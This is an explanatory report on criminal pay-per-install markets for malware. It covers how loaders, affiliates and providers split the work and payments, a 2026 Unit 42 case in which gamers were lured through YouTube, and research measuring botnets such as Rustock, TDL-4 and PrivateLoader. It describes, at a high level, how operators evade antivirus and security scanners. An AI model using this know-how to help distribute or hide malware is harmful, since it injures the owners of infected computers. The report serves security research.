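# Pay-per-install markets: how criminals buy the spread of malware

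## What is a pay-per-install market, and how does it differ from malware that spreads itself?

Pay-per-install (PPI) is a trade in which a buyer pays a seller for each computer on which the seller installs the buyer's program. Part of this trade is a legal advertising business. In the criminal part, the program is malware, which is software designed to harm computers or their users, and the seller installs it without the computer owner's consent. Criminals have bought infections this way since at least the mid-2000s, and they still do. *Untracked Nightmares* (Dudas, 2026) describes a marketplace that had been infecting machines on behalf of other criminals for at least two years, partly through YouTube channels that lured young gamers.

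Buying infections is simple, and the client does not need to know how to break into a computer. *The Underground Economy of the Pay-Per-Install (PPI) Business*, by Kevin Stevens of the security company SecureWorks, describes Installs Market, a website that was selling infections by country in early 2010. A client who wanted a thousand infected computers in the United States chose the country, sent the site a program and paid, probably between $100 and $180 at the going rates. The site then ran the program on a thousand American machines. This was not a large order, since the site's own chart showed an average of about 69,000 installs a day over four weeks.

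Much of the trade's vocabulary comes from *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, for which Caballero, Grier and colleagues infiltrated four such services between August 2010 and February 2011. An install is one counted installation of a program on one computer. The client buys installs, and the provider is the service that sells them. Many providers buy all their infections from affiliates, distributors who earn a fee for each computer they infect. One affiliate may hide malware in a pirated game on a file-sharing network, while another may run a web page that exploits a security flaw in the visitor's browser. The client does not see which method infected a given computer.

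The affiliate usually installs a loader, a small program that fetches and runs the clients' programs and reports back so that the provider can keep its accounts. (Caballero and colleagues call it a downloader. Riehle's *Operation Endgame Takes Down Droppers* uses "dropper" for malware that installs other malware.) The client's program might be an infostealer, which copies passwords and other private data; Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* gives StealC as an example. Or it might turn the computer into a bot, a machine that an operator controls remotely. A group of bots under one operator is a botnet, and the computer that sends them commands is the command server.

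One loader can serve clients with different aims. An operator known as "Superstar" ran the Smokeloader botnet as a pay-per-install service, and its customers used their access to record keystrokes, watch webcams, deploy ransomware and mine cryptocurrency, according to the Europol statement in The Hacker News' *Europol Arrests Five SmokeLoader Clients* (2025).

### Slammer, a worm that found its own victims

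A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to the next, so it needs no affiliates or provider. Every computer it infects becomes a source of further infections. Slammer, also known as Sapphire, is an unusually well-measured example that began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed its growth using monitors on several networks, including an otherwise unused network at the University of Wisconsin that logged every packet it received.

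Slammer exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database. An infected machine picked internet addresses at random and sent each of them a single packet of 404 bytes. That one packet was enough to infect a vulnerable server, which then started doing the same. The sender did not have to wait for a reply, so the capacity of its internet connection was the main limit on its speed. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. At that pace, one infection becomes about 130 within a minute. Code Red, a 2001 worm that had to wait for replies, took about 37 minutes to double.

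This kind of growth slows on its own. As Slammer spread, more of its packets reached computers that were immune or already infected, and its traffic clogged the networks it was using. Within ten minutes it had infected at least 75,000 machines, more than 90 percent of those that were vulnerable. Many network operators began blocking its packets within the hour, which relieved the congestion but did nothing to limit the spread. Servers with the patch that Microsoft had released months earlier were safe throughout.

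A worm such as Slammer spreads from machines it has already infected to other vulnerable machines it can reach. In a pay-per-install market, a client grows a botnet by paying a seller for each new infection. If the client buys a thousand bots, the botnet stays at that size, or shrinks as owners clean their machines, until the client places another order.

Buying infections is slower than releasing a worm. If its chart was accurate, Installs Market delivered nearly as many infections in an average day as the Slammer worm did in total, but Slammer took only ten minutes. However, the site could deliver as many again the next day, and clients had a good deal of control over the result. About 43 percent of Slammer's victims were in the United States and 12 percent in South Korea, presumably because that was where the unpatched servers were. A PPI client can ask for infections in a single country,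 and can stop and start at will. Caballero and colleagues suggest that this control also helps keep bought infections quiet, since a botnet operator can push out new bots whenever it is convenient. Slammer, by contrast, drew worldwide attention by knocking out networks and cash machines, even though it carried no destructive payload.

Patches also disrupt pay-per-install less than they disrupt self-spreading malware. A worm that depends on one flaw can't infect machines where that flaw is patched. An affiliate who loses a browser exploit can go back to spreading malware through pirated games, and the client may never notice the change. For this reason, Caballero and colleagues argue that analysts should separate how a machine was compromised from the malware that later runs on it. In their view, it may make little sense to classify malware by infection method, beyond whether it spreads itself.

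Some operations combine self-spreading malware with pay-per-install, because an affiliate can use a worm to infect the machines on which it then sells installations. In *Money Bots*, Naraine (2006) reported on an attacker who built a botnet with a worm that exploited a Windows flaw and took over more than 7,700 machines within 24 hours. The attacker then loaded them with advertising software from DollarRevenue, a company that paid a commission per installation. The German Honeynet Project, which was monitoring the botnet, estimated that the attacker earned about $430 in a day.

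### From adware to trojans

Payment per install began with adware, DollarRevenue's line of business. Adware tracks what people do online and shows them pop-up advertisements, and in the early 2000s its makers paid others to install it on as many computers as possible. *In the Matter of Zango, Inc* (2006), a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission, describes one such company, which had earlier traded as 180solutions and had distributed adware since at least 2002. Zango paid affiliates, who recruited sub-affiliates, and between them they bundled the adware with free screen savers, games and browser upgrades, often without adequately telling the user. In other cases, the complaint alleged, they installed it through security holes in the browser, with no notice. The adware was installed more than 70 million times on computers in the United States.

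Edelman (2004) had independently documented the silent installations before the regulator acted. In *Who Profits from Security Holes?*, he visited a single web page on a fresh copy of Windows XP and recorded at least 16 programs installing themselves without a prompt or a licence. One was adware from 180solutions, which promised at the time that its programs arrived only with the user's consent. Edelman also pointed to a 2003 message in which 180solutions staff offered seven cents per installation.

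When a company pays per install and checks little, affiliates can earn more by not asking users for permission, because asking reduces the number of installs. The FTC alleged that 180solutions kept some high-volume affiliates for as long as seventeen months after learning that their installs were unauthorized. Under the settlement the FTC announced, the company gave up $3 million and had to obtain users' express consent and monitor its distributors.

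By then other services openly paid for infections. eWeek's *Drive-By Download Sites Chauffeur Spyware* (2005) describes iFrameDollars, which had been active since December 2004 and presented itself as an affiliate program for websites that infect their visitors. It sent website owners a snippet of code containing a browser exploit and paid them per thousand installs. The security company iDefense found that a loader arrived on a victim's computer and downloaded 111 programs. These included further loaders, trojans (malware that poses as something harmless or hides its purpose) that opened a back door into the machine, and one adware product from a company in Massachusetts.

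Stevens found that by about 2010 most pay-per-install (PPI) sites were distributing spyware and malware, though some still dealt in adware. The Register's *Malware ecosystem thrives thanks to pay-per-install fees* describes the same shift in the affiliate system, from firms such as 180solutions to groups distributing some of the worst trojans of the time.

iFrameDollars itself seems to have lasted, under other names. Caballero and colleagues follow one service, which they call LoaderAdv, through a series of brands between 2005 and 2011: iFrameDollars, then iFrameCash, iFrameDollars again, InstallsCash, Earning4U and finally GangstaBucks. They worked from archived copies of the websites, forum advertisements and earlier analysts' reports, so the chain is an inference, and some links look firmer than others. For the step from InstallsCash to Earning4U, Stevens noted that the first site vanished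 at around the time the second became active, with similar prices and the same choice of Russian or English. The last step is harder to judge from outward signs. When GangstaBucks appeared at the end of 2010, its terms closely resembled those of DogmaMillions, a different service that had recently shut down, according to SC Magazine's *Little orphan Olmarik loves daddy GangstaBucks*. Similar terms may show only that everyone in the business copied everyone else.

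### Underground and commercial installs

The advertising business that gave rise to the criminal market continued alongside it. In *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software*, Thomas, Elices Crespo and colleagues monitored four of the largest commercial networks for a year from January 2015. These networks were organized like the criminal ones but used more respectable names for the participants. "Advertisers" paid to have their software installed, "publishers" bundled it with popular downloads, and the network handled the offers and the money between them. The networks were mostly private companies, many backed by venture capital, and one of the largest firms in the field reported revenue of $460 million for 2014.

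A screen that asks the user to agree is supposed to set the commercial trade apart. The underground trade relies on silent installs, which happen without the informed consent of the computer's owner. Caballero and colleagues used consent as their boundary because it spared them from deciding which programs count as malware.

This definition is adequate but hard to apply, because consent comes in degrees. Thomas and colleagues show one installer in which a single click on "accept" installed eight additional programs. They found that the networks' practices ranged from dialogues that let the user opt out to silent installs, and that the network usually decided how much to ask. Someone who clicked "accept" to get a free video player had agreed to something, but it would be a stretch to call that informed consent.

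In a typical week, 59 percent of the roughly 160 software families that the commercial networks distributed were flagged by at least one of the 61 antivirus engines that the researchers consulted. This does not settle the matter either, because a single detection was enough to count. The networks' conduct seems to be stronger evidence, since companies confident of their users' consent would have had little reason to avoid notice. Their installers checked which antivirus product a computer was running and chose offers that it would not catch. Some of the programs lay dormant for 20 days so that the unwanted advertisements would not start right after installation.

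Criminal services also distributed adware. In August 2010, LoaderAdv, an entirely criminal service, distributed an adware product named SmartAdsSolutions on 26 days, alongside spam bots and password stealers. Security companies disagree about whether to classify such software as malware. Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2020), in *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, distinguish malware from "potentially unwanted programs", which are not malicious but may still harm privacy or performance. They add that vendors sometimes put spyware in the first category and sometimes in the second.

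Commercial software bundling and malware distribution are still easily confused. *Fake-download campaign uses trojanized installers to deliver monetization payloads* (Xu, 2026), which Microsoft published in November 2026, describes tampered installers that delivered several "monetization offers" at once. A commercial bundle does much the same, but in this campaign a trojan put the offers on the computer.

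## How does a bought infection get from order to payment?

In April 2026, someone at an organization searched the web for a Bluetooth driver, clicked one of the top results and ran what looked like an installer. Someone at an unrelated organization did the same when looking for WinDirStat, a free tool that shows what is using disk space. The infections were a week apart, and the two installers delivered the same three pieces of malware. Dudas of Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced both infections to one pay-per-install marketplace, which Unit 42 calls CL-CRI-1171.

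The steps between order and payment are the easiest part of such a transaction to observe. Unit 42 could examine the lure, the loader and the programs the loader brought in, but did not report what clients ordered or what anyone paid. Caballero and colleagues give an older but more complete account of the order and the payment.

### The order

The client chooses the countries, sends a program and pays, as at Installs Market. The price is per unique install, so a program that runs twice on the same machine should count once. The client usually also has to keep antivirus software from recognizing the program, while the provider does the same for its loader. Both use tools that change a file's contents without changing what it does. In August 2010, clients replaced their files in this way every 11 days on average, and the people behind one fake antivirus product, Securitysuite, did so more than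 twice a day.

A provider that relies on affiliates gives each one a copy of the loader marked with that affiliate's number, much as an online shop might give each referrer a personal link. The fake Bluetooth driver had the number 2855, and the fake WinDirStat had 3075.

The loader downloads clients' programs only after it starts running, so the provider can swap one program for another while affiliates keep distributing the same file. LoaderAdv, a long-lived service that had begun as iFrameDollars, did this. In August 2010, one of the web addresses built into its loader mostly returned Securitysuite or an adware product. It also returned a password stealer for about 11 hours and the loader of GoldInstall, another pay-per-install service, for about three days. Affiliates spreading LoaderAdv's loader that month were helping all of these clients, probably without knowing who they were.

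### The lure and the gate

CL-CRI-1171 found its victims through YouTube and through search engines. On YouTube, Unit 42 identified eleven channels with hundreds of thousands of subscribers between them and millions of views. The videos gave gamers real advice on raising frame rates, fixing crashes and adjusting settings, and then offered a "tool" or "optimization pack" through a link in the description. The link led to a blog page with instructions, and from there to the download. (YouTube closed the channels after Unit 42 reported them.)

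The search-engine route used poisoned results, malicious pages that criminals had pushed up the rankings. Victims landed on what looked like a file-hosting site, watched an animation of a virus scan and downloaded a tampered copy of the program they wanted. This route reached a more professional audience, presumably because people also search for drivers and disk tools at work. Some of the infected machines belonged to government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. A client who ordered installs from this marketplace could plausibly have received both a teenager's gaming computer and a government workstation in one batch.

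Both routes led to the same servers, which checked each visitor before releasing the loader. Each visitor's link contained a record of their operating system, browser and internet address, the site they had come from and the exact words they had searched for. If the record was valid and recent, the visitor got the loader. Security scanners and analysts mostly got a broken link or a copy of the download page for WinRAR, a legitimate program. Dudas says this is why such an active campaign had left almost no public trace.

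Unit 42 used the same records to find the YouTube channels. It decoded hundreds of the records with the help of AI, found full titles of YouTube videos among the searches for cracked software and game cheats, and looked up those titles.

Sorting visitors can be a business in its own right. *Impersonation, Click Hijacking, and TDS* (Bukhteyev, 2026) describes Check Point Research's investigation of a different operation, which ran more than 100 websites imitating free software projects, including Ghidra, a tool that malware analysts use. A visitor's first click on "download" went to a traffic distribution system, which sends people to different destinations based on factors such as their country, their browser and whether they are using a VPN. Some visitors received RemusStealer, an infostealer that takes data from more than 20 browsers. Others were offered harmless software such as the Opera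 browser, particularly if they had tried before from the same address.

Bukhteyev thinks the operators probably built these sites to collect visitors and make money from them in any way they could, with malware distributors among the customers, rather than mainly to spread malware. If so, the division of labour can begin one step before the affiliate, with one person attracting the visitors and another paying for the chance to infect them.

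### On the victim's computer

Once the victim opens the file, the loader contacts the provider's server. In CL-CRI-1171, this was a second check. The loader stopped if the server returned "no" and launched every program it had for that machine if the server returned "ok". The operator's code called each program's slot an "offer", the term commercial networks use for the software they bundle.

The April infections contained three offers. Insomnia RAT is a remote access trojan that lets its operator run commands on the machine. ARKTunnel relays network traffic through the victim's computer. Docro Hijacker takes over searches in the Chrome browser, where it can insert advertisements and rewrite referral links so that its operator collects the commission. Each communicated with its own servers in its own way, and the loader's role ended once it had started all three.

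Dudas thinks the programs in such a bundle come from unrelated buyers who happen to share a victim. Their separate servers and purposes fit that reading well, but would also fit one client with several businesses. A June 2026 infection strengthens the case for a marketplace, because the same loader delivered two entirely different programs, GCleaner and Socks5Systemz.

Unit 42 also found more than 10,000 distinct samples of the loader, each of which could deliver its own combination of programs. The number of samples is a poor measure of the number of victims, because one file can infect many computers and a provider can easily produce new files. When Caballero and colleagues asked a service called Zlob for one affiliate's loader 27 times in a row, they received 27 different working files. Dudas attributes hundreds of infections to the marketplace and considers them a small part of the total.

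Such bundles have long been part of the trade. Caballero and colleagues ran a single LoaderAdv loader in a controlled environment and let it download everything it was sent. In under ten minutes, the machine had received two well-known spam bots, several programs that steal private data, and GoldInstall loaders, which then downloaded more programs.

A provider can also fill orders for particular countries when the loader makes its request. The victim's internet address shows roughly where the machine is, so the server can send programs whose clients have paid for that location. To test this, Caballero and colleagues sent requests from 15 countries and compared the programs they received. They received Rustock, a spam bot, more or less everywhere, but received Gleishug, which generates fraudulent clicks on advertisements, only when they appeared to be in the United States.

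This difference makes sense given how the programs earn money. A spam bot needs little more than an internet address to send mail from. A fake antivirus product has to frighten people in a language they read and then accept a form of payment they use.

Some providers sorted victims more carefully than others. GoldInstall had two loaders, one of which received a list of programs that depended on the victim's country, while the other fetched the same programs everywhere. CL-CRI-1171's gate recorded internet addresses, so it could have sorted victims by country, but Dudas describes it only as a way to keep analysts out.

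### The report back and the payments

After running the clients' programs, the loader reports to the provider. In the services that Caballero and colleagues studied, this report contained the affiliate's number, and the provider credited the affiliate only after receiving it. If antivirus software stopped the loader before then, the affiliate earned nothing. The researchers imitated the loader's requests to collect the programs that providers were distributing, a technique they called milking. They tried never to send the final report, so that no affiliate would get credit for their experiment.

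CL-CRI-1171 kept more detailed accounts. Its loader labelled the outcome of each slot as "offer_execution", "offer_execution_fail" or "offer_exists". The last presumably meant that the program was already on the machine, so a client paying per unique install would owe nothing for it. Docro Hijacker's installer also reported success or failure to a separate tracker. That would let whoever ran the tracker keep an independent count, which is useful because buyers and sellers can disagree about the number of installs.

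The client pays the provider, which pays the affiliate and keeps the difference. Caballero and colleagues write that the client sends payment along with the program, while the affiliate is paid only for confirmed installs. The provider therefore seems to hold the client's money before it owes the affiliate anything, and several clients may be paying for the same machine. The affiliate spends time or money finding victims before it is paid, and has to trust the provider's count of installs.

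The same person can both buy and sell installs. Among the programs collected from GoldInstall, Caballero and colleagues found the LoaderAdv loader with affiliate number 701. This affiliate was evidently buying installs from GoldInstall and selling them to LoaderAdv, and did so for four days in the United States, Canada and Europe. The researchers suspect arbitrage, with LoaderAdv paying its affiliates more for an infection in these places than GoldInstall charged its clients. They also found affiliates who bought installs from the same service they sold to.

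An arrangement like this puts two loaders on the victim's machine instead of one, each with its own set of clients. It also makes the infection harder to trace to its origin, because LoaderAdv would have recorded these installs under affiliate 701, who may never have dealt with a victim directly.

### Direct and affiliate providers

Some providers infect machines themselves instead of using affiliates. Caballero and colleagues call these direct services, and the others affiliate services. The two look much the same to the client, who in either case hands over a program and money and waits for installs. A direct provider keeps the whole price but must run its own lures and replace them when they stop working. An affiliate provider gives up part of the price to use many distributors and methods at once, and it pays distributors only when they succeed.

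It is not entirely clear whether CL-CRI-1171 is a direct or an affiliate service. Dudas describes these marketplaces in general as direct services, in which an operator compromises machines and auctions access to several buyers. But the loader carries affiliate numbers, and Unit 42 identified several servers as trackers for affiliates' installs. The numbers also differed between the two April infections, although both victims had come through search results and received the same three programs. This looks more like an affiliate service, or perhaps a mixture of the two. A direct provider might still number its own lures to see which performed best, so the numbers alone aren't enough to tell which kind of service it is.

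If the YouTube channels belonged to affiliates, the people who made the videos may never have had contact with whoever ran Insomnia RAT, or known that the program existed. If the provider ran the channels itself, the operation was much more centralized than its many loader samples might suggest.

### Why divide the work?

A criminal who works alone must both infect computers and make money from them, which take different skills. Whoever ran the YouTube channels had to make videos that gamers wanted to watch and build an audience. Whoever ran Docro Hijacker needed a fake search engine, search-redirection rules that the program refreshed every hour, and a way to collect advertising revenue. Knowing how to do the other's job would not have helped either of them much, and pay-per-install let each profit without learning it.

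Someone with a working infostealer and no audience can order installs today, whereas building a following on YouTube might take months. The client also doesn't need to stay with one provider. Of the 20 malware families that Caballero and colleagues collected most persistently in August 2010, seven came from more than one provider. Some of those families were kits that unrelated criminals could buy and use separately, so the figure overstates how often a single client used several providers. The researchers still concluded that clients did not feel tied to one.

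Affiliates benefit because they can sell whatever machines they infect. A popular game cheat will attract people from many countries, on home and office machines, and no single scheme is likely to suit them all. An affiliate who sold only fake antivirus software in English would earn little from a victim who reads Korean. A provider with many clients is more likely to find a use for that machine, and can pay the affiliate even if it doesn't.

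Affiliates may also be botnet operators who already have a source of income. Caballero and colleagues point out that such an operator can order existing bots to install loaders from one or more providers and collect a payment from each provider. In doing so, the operator gives up exclusive control of the machines. Each added program also makes the owner more likely to notice a problem and clean the computer, in which case the operator would lose the bot.

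The division of labour also has drawbacks, since the provider takes a share and everyone involved has to trust records that someone else keeps. One would expect distributors to do without clients when they can easily make money from a victim themselves, and some recent cases suggest this is happening.

### Installers that rent out the victim's computer

The fake-download campaign that Xu reported for Microsoft in November 2026 made its money by using victims' computers. According to IntelFusions' *Fake cracked-software installers rent out victims' PCs* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's findings, the lures included cracked audio plugins, PC games, auto-clickers and tools for unlocking phones. Microsoft confirmed that the campaign had three sources of income.

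Some installers added proxyware, which routes other people's internet traffic through a computer. They set WorldProxyPool to run whenever the machine started and added a second task that checked on it every five minutes. In another chain, a tampered bundle of audio plugins installed software from CharityEngine and BOINC, distributed-computing systems that run calculations on large numbers of ordinary PCs. The remaining installers added unrequested utility programs with names such as "Windows Manager". Microsoft stressed that some of these products may have legitimate uses and said the harm lay in installing them silently.

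The accounting was much like that of CL-CRI-1171. Each offer succeeded or failed independently, so blocking one did not stop the rest. The installer reported each result in a message marked "offer_execution" or "offer_execution_fail", along with values that identified the offer, the affiliate, the download network and the placement. Such detailed tracking for one free game suggests that several parties expected a share of the money.

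Both this operation and the one Unit 42 described also used Inno Setup, a legitimate tool for building Windows installers, and gave their programs numbered names in the same style. Microsoft's antivirus product detects some of the related files as "OfferLoader", Unit 42's name for the loader of CL-CRI-1171. A common loader would explain these similarities, but it would not show that the same people run both operations, since criminals can sell, share or copy a loader. IntelFusions does not connect the two.

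Proxyware comes with a built-in way to make money from an infection. People who choose to install it share their bandwidth with the proxy company's customers and receive a small cut. When a criminal installs it on someone else's computer, the cut goes to the criminal. IntelFusions' *Proxyware hides as a Copilot service on hijacked PCs* (2026) draws on research by the security company AhnLab to describe a group that did this in South Korea during the second half of 2026. The group's loader supplied the attackers' own account credentials for at least one of the four proxy products it used, so that the earnings would go to them.

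This group reused computers it had infected in earlier campaigns, where its loader was still running and waiting for instructions. Every instruction AhnLab observed was to install proxyware. One of the products was DigitalPulse, which the security company LevelBlue had found in an earlier case of malware installing a proxy on victims' machines.

The Korean group was in effect its own client. It had the infected machines and could earn from them through proxy companies without finding a buyer for installs, though the same loader would have worked equally well for a buyer. The offer and affiliate values in Microsoft's case suggest a more conventional arrangement, in which whoever distributed the cracked games was probably not the person who collected the proxy income.

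## How much malware spreads this way, and which botnets grew by it?

Nobody has counted how many of the world's infected computers were infected through pay-per-install. Providers have the best records but seldom share them, except in advertisements. Researchers have measured which programs the providers distribute, how common those programs are and, for a few botnets, how many machines they gained. It seems fairly clear from this work that most of the malware families that were most common in 2010 appeared in the market in some form, but it is much less clear how many infections the market caused.

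### What the providers were distributing

The most thorough evidence about malware comes from Caballero and colleagues, who milked four affiliate services: LoaderAdv, GoldInstall, Virut and Zlob. Each loader needed its own "milker" to imitate its requests. Building one took about a day if the loader contained a list of web addresses, but two to five days if it used its own encrypted protocol, because the researchers had to extract and reuse parts of the loader's code. Zlob banned one of their computers during testing, and they got back in by changing its internet address.

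The milkers for LoaderAdv, GoldInstall and Virut sent their requests through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, so the requests appeared to come from 15 countries. Zlob did not accept connections from Tor, so the researchers reached it from rented cloud servers in two countries and did not start until January 2011.

Between August 2010 and February 2011, the milkers made 1,060,895 downloads. About two thirds came from LoaderAdv and a third from GoldInstall, with fewer than 5,000 from Virut and about 500 from Zlob. The total doesn't measure infections, since the milkers requested the same programs repeatedly from many countries and none of these downloads infected anyone. The downloads contained only 9,153 distinct files, and fewer programs than that, because clients replaced their files so often. Securitysuite accounted for at least 100 of the files in August alone.

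To identify the files, the researchers ran them on an isolated network and grouped them by the traffic they produced. They found 57 families in August, 35 of which matched names that security companies already used. The 57 families accounted for 92 percent of the month's 313,791 downloads, and most of the rest seem to have been corrupted files that would not run. The same traffic signatures matched 77 percent of October's downloads, so the main clients probably did not change much between August and October. However, the signatures matched only 36 percent of August's distinct files, so the researchers may have missed some small clients.

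The researchers then compared their August collection with a list of the 20 malware families that FireEye, a security company, had seen most often on its network from April to June 2010. They had downloaded 12 of them. They had not found Autoit, Buzus, Conficker, Koobface or Storm 2.0, and they could not tell whether they had the other three, whose names seemed to be generic labels. Twelve is a high number for one month of milking, especially since they had not yet started on Zlob. Several other providers were operating at the time, so a broader search might have found more.

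### Did most infected computers come from this market?

When the study came out in June 2011, MIT Technology Review's *Most Malware Tied to ‘Pay-Per-Install’ Market* reported that the majority of infected personal computers may have become infected through this trade. The journalist who wrote the article repeated the claim on his own site in *Pay-Per-Install a Major Source of Badness* (Krebs, 2011). In the Technology Review article, Vern Paxson, one of the researchers, called pay-per-install "potentially the number one vector for badness", which is a more careful claim because the most common route need not account for a majority of infections.

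The claim seems to rest on the 12 families out of 20, which are a majority of the families on a list. FireEye also published each family's share of what it detected, and Caballero and colleagues reproduce these shares. Adding them up gives a different picture:

| Malware families | Number | Share of FireEye's detections |
|---|---|---|
| In the top 20, found at a provider | 12 | 31.7% |
| In the top 20, uncertain | 3 | 8.2% |
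| In the top 20, not found | 5 | 8.9% |
| Outside the top 20 | not given | 51.3% |

Even if clients had paid for every infection by the 12 families, those infections would make up about a third of the total. For the press claim to be true, another 18 percentage points would be needed, most of them from families outside the top 20. This is possible, because the researchers collected many families that were not on FireEye's list, including the spam bot Grum and the infostealer Spyeye.

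On the other hand, a third is probably too high for the 12 families. A family that one criminal distributes through a provider may also spread in other ways. Four of the families, Palevo, Zbot, Alureon and Bredolab, were kits, and they account for 13.4 of the 31.7 points. If one Zbot user bought installs, all of Zbot counts as found, including the botnets of other users who never paid for an install.

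Thomas and colleagues later reviewed the earlier work and concluded that it had linked notorious malware to pay-per-install without determining whether this was the main way such malware spread. *Measuring PUP Prevalence and PUP Distribution through Pay-Per-Install Services* (2016), by Kotzias, Bilge and Caballero, instead cites the finding by Grier and colleagues in *Manufacturing Compromise* (2012) that drive-by downloads dominated. In a drive-by download, a web page infects a visitor's computer through a security flaw.

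That finding is weaker evidence against pay-per-install than it might seem, because the same infection can be both a drive-by download and a sale. Affiliates used drive-by downloads, and iFrameDollars paid website owners to host them.

The evidence neither proves the press claim nor rules it out. A safer conclusion is that in 2010 more than half of the most common malware families had at least one user who paid for installs. Even this needs qualifying, because a few of the 12 families were mainly on the selling side of the market.

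### Palevo and Virut

Palevo topped FireEye's list with 7.5 percent of detections, almost a quarter of the total for the 12 families. It was a worm that could copy itself for free through USB drives, instant messages and file-sharing programs, yet someone was paying for installs of it nearly every day in August 2010. Caballero and colleagues found one version on 29 of the month's 31 days, at both GoldInstall and LoaderAdv, and another version on 14 days at GoldInstall.

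The researchers do not explain why. A worm spreads only to machines it can reach, so an operator might buy installs to give it new starting points in other countries or networks. They might also want to replace lost bots faster than the worm could.

When a worm is installed through the market and then also copies itself, it is hard to say how much of its growth the operator bought. Suppose an operator pays for one Palevo install and the worm then copies itself to two more computers. The operator has paid for a third of the infections, but without the purchase there might have been none. FireEye would have detected three infected machines, with no way to tell which one came from the market.

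Virut's operators, by contrast, sold installs on the machines it infected. Virut was a virus that inserted itself into other program files, so it could spread when people shared files or drives. Its operators were small sellers compared with others in the study. In August 2010, the milkers received 15 distinct files from Virut, from three families, whereas a single group of LoaderAdv addresses supplied 31 families. Four of the six addresses Virut used were on a domain registered with the same details as its command server, so some of these programs may have belonged to the operators themselves.

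Caballero and colleagues count Virut among the 12 families that bought infections, but they mostly describe it as selling them. Something similar may apply to Hiloti, Bredolab and Piptea, which they also label as loaders or pay-per-install malware. When one provider distributes another's loader, the buyer may be an affiliate reselling installs, like LoaderAdv's affiliate 701, rather than the loader's owner building a botnet.

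The estimate depends a good deal on whether the worm Palevo is included. Without it, the 12 families' share would fall from 32 to 24 percent. Removing Virut would hardly change the total, since Virut made up only 0.9 percent of FireEye's detections.

### Rustock, a client every day

LoaderAdv distributed Rustock, a spam botnet, on all 31 days of August 2010. LoaderAdv's loader used 19 web addresses that month, not counting duplicates on a backup domain. Three supplied only Rustock, and the other 16 supplied all 31 of the families mentioned above. Rustock's operators replaced their file about every two days, so they were paying attention to the campaign.

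Rustock's operators seem to have bought installs steadily, while those of other spam botnets bought them less regularly. Grum was available on 20 days of the month, and Pushdo in short bursts. Programs for flooding websites with traffic also appeared intermittently, and the researchers suggest that their operators may have bought bots only when they had an attack to carry out.

The milkers downloaded Rustock 61,017 times, about a fifth of everything they collected in August. This count again reflects how often they asked and doesn't measure how many computers received Rustock through LoaderAdv. Rustock ranked sixth on FireEye's list, with 2.7 percent of detections, which gives a rough idea of the botnet's importance. When Microsoft and several security companies crippled it in March 2011, it had long been one of the most active spam botnets in the world, according to MIT Technology Review.

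Rustock may have become large because it bought installs so steadily, but a month of constant buying isn't enough to show this. Some of the new bots may only have replaced lost ones, so the botnet could have grown quickly, slowly or not at all during that month.

### TDL-4 and its partner programme

Actual infection counts exist for TDL-4, the fourth version of the TDSS malware family. TDSS first appeared in 2008, and some security companies called it Alureon. TDL-4 started before Windows did, which helped it hide itself and other malware on the computer.

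According to Kaspersky's *TDL4*, published in 2011, the creators of TDL-4 recruited affiliates through partner programmes to spread the malware and paid them per thousand installations. Affiliates could use any method they liked, and mostly planted it on pornographic sites, sites with pirated material, and video and file storage services. The affiliate's program checked which version of Windows the victim had, then downloaded TDL-4. In this arrangement, the botnet's owner deals more or less directly with affiliates, and no provider has to find clients for the machines.

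TDL-4 infected 4,524,488 computers in the first three months of 2011, or about 50,000 a day, according to botnet statistics that Kaspersky obtained from three databases in Moldova, Lithuania and the United States. Nearly a third of the infected computers were in the United States. Kaspersky got the statistics by working out how the bots communicated with their servers and sending its own requests.

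This number is more trustworthy than most botnet figures because it comes from the operators' own records, which they had no reason to exaggerate. It may still include some computers twice, because the server gave each copy of TDL-4 an identifier when it first connected, and a computer that was cleaned and reinfected might have looked like a new one.

Kaspersky also gives 4.5 million as the size of the botnet, which does not follow from the count. Some of the computers infected in January were probably clean by the end of March, while others infected before January may still have been in the botnet. The operators could have controlled considerably fewer or more bots at any one time.

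The statistics included no Russian computers. Kaspersky suggests this was because the partner programmes did not pay for infections in Russia. A worm that picked its victims at random, as Slammer did, would almost certainly have infected some. Their absence is therefore good evidence that payments determined where TDL-4 spread, though the operators could also have refused Russian machines outright to avoid trouble with the local police. Kaspersky also said in a press release on the same findings that TDL-4's creators did not expand the network themselves but paid third parties to do it.

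Caballero and colleagues had also found TDSS at two other providers, LoaderAdv and GoldInstall, on 19 days of August 2010. Either its creators were buying installs from these providers, or their affiliates were buying them to resell.

TDL-4 in turn installed nearly 30 other malicious programs in the first half of 2011, including fake antivirus products, adware and the Pushdo spam bot. A computer that an affiliate had infected for TDL-4's owners could soon be part of someone else's botnet too.

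Kelihos, another spam botnet, also grew through affiliates. CrowdStrike's *Farewell to Kelihos and ZOMBIE SPIDER* describes how the botnet's operator ran a pay-per-install service whose affiliates spread the Kelihos malware. By 2017, Kelihos was often sending spam that carried other criminals' malware, including banking trojans and ransomware.

### PrivateLoader

PrivateLoader is a loader, so as it spreads, a provider's supply of machines grows. Intel 471's *PrivateLoader* (2022) brought it to public attention in February of that year. The loader first powered a Russian pay-per-install service called ruzki, and later one called InstallsKey.

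PrivateLoader infected more than a million computers in 2023, an average of almost 3,300 a day, according to research cited by Tavares in *Hunting PrivateLoader*, which the security company Bitsight published in early 2024. By then the rate had risen to about 5,000 a day. That figure is less certain because it comes from a social media post by the researcher who produced the 2023 estimate and an advertisement by the provider InstallsKey. InstallsKey had an obvious reason to exaggerate, but the researcher's post suggested a similar rate. Tavares projected that PrivateLoader could infect close to two million computers in 2024 if that pace continued.

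Most victims were looking for pirated software and found websites that PrivateLoader's distributors had pushed up the search rankings. Bitsight's data, which covered only a small part of the botnet, showed more infections in Africa, Asia and South America. Tavares thinks this may be because software piracy is more common in emerging economies. *Tracking PrivateLoader*, an earlier Bitsight report, had found a significant share of infections in India and Brazil. TDL-4's infections were concentrated in a country where affiliates earned a lot per machine, whereas the location of PrivateLoader's seems to have depended more on where people would download pirated software.

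The presumed operator, "doZKey", also used other loaders to enlarge the botnet, including Smokeloader, the malware behind "Superstar's" pay-per-install service. A provider was thus getting some of its machines from another botnet, presumably for a fee, though Tavares does not say how many machines or on what terms.

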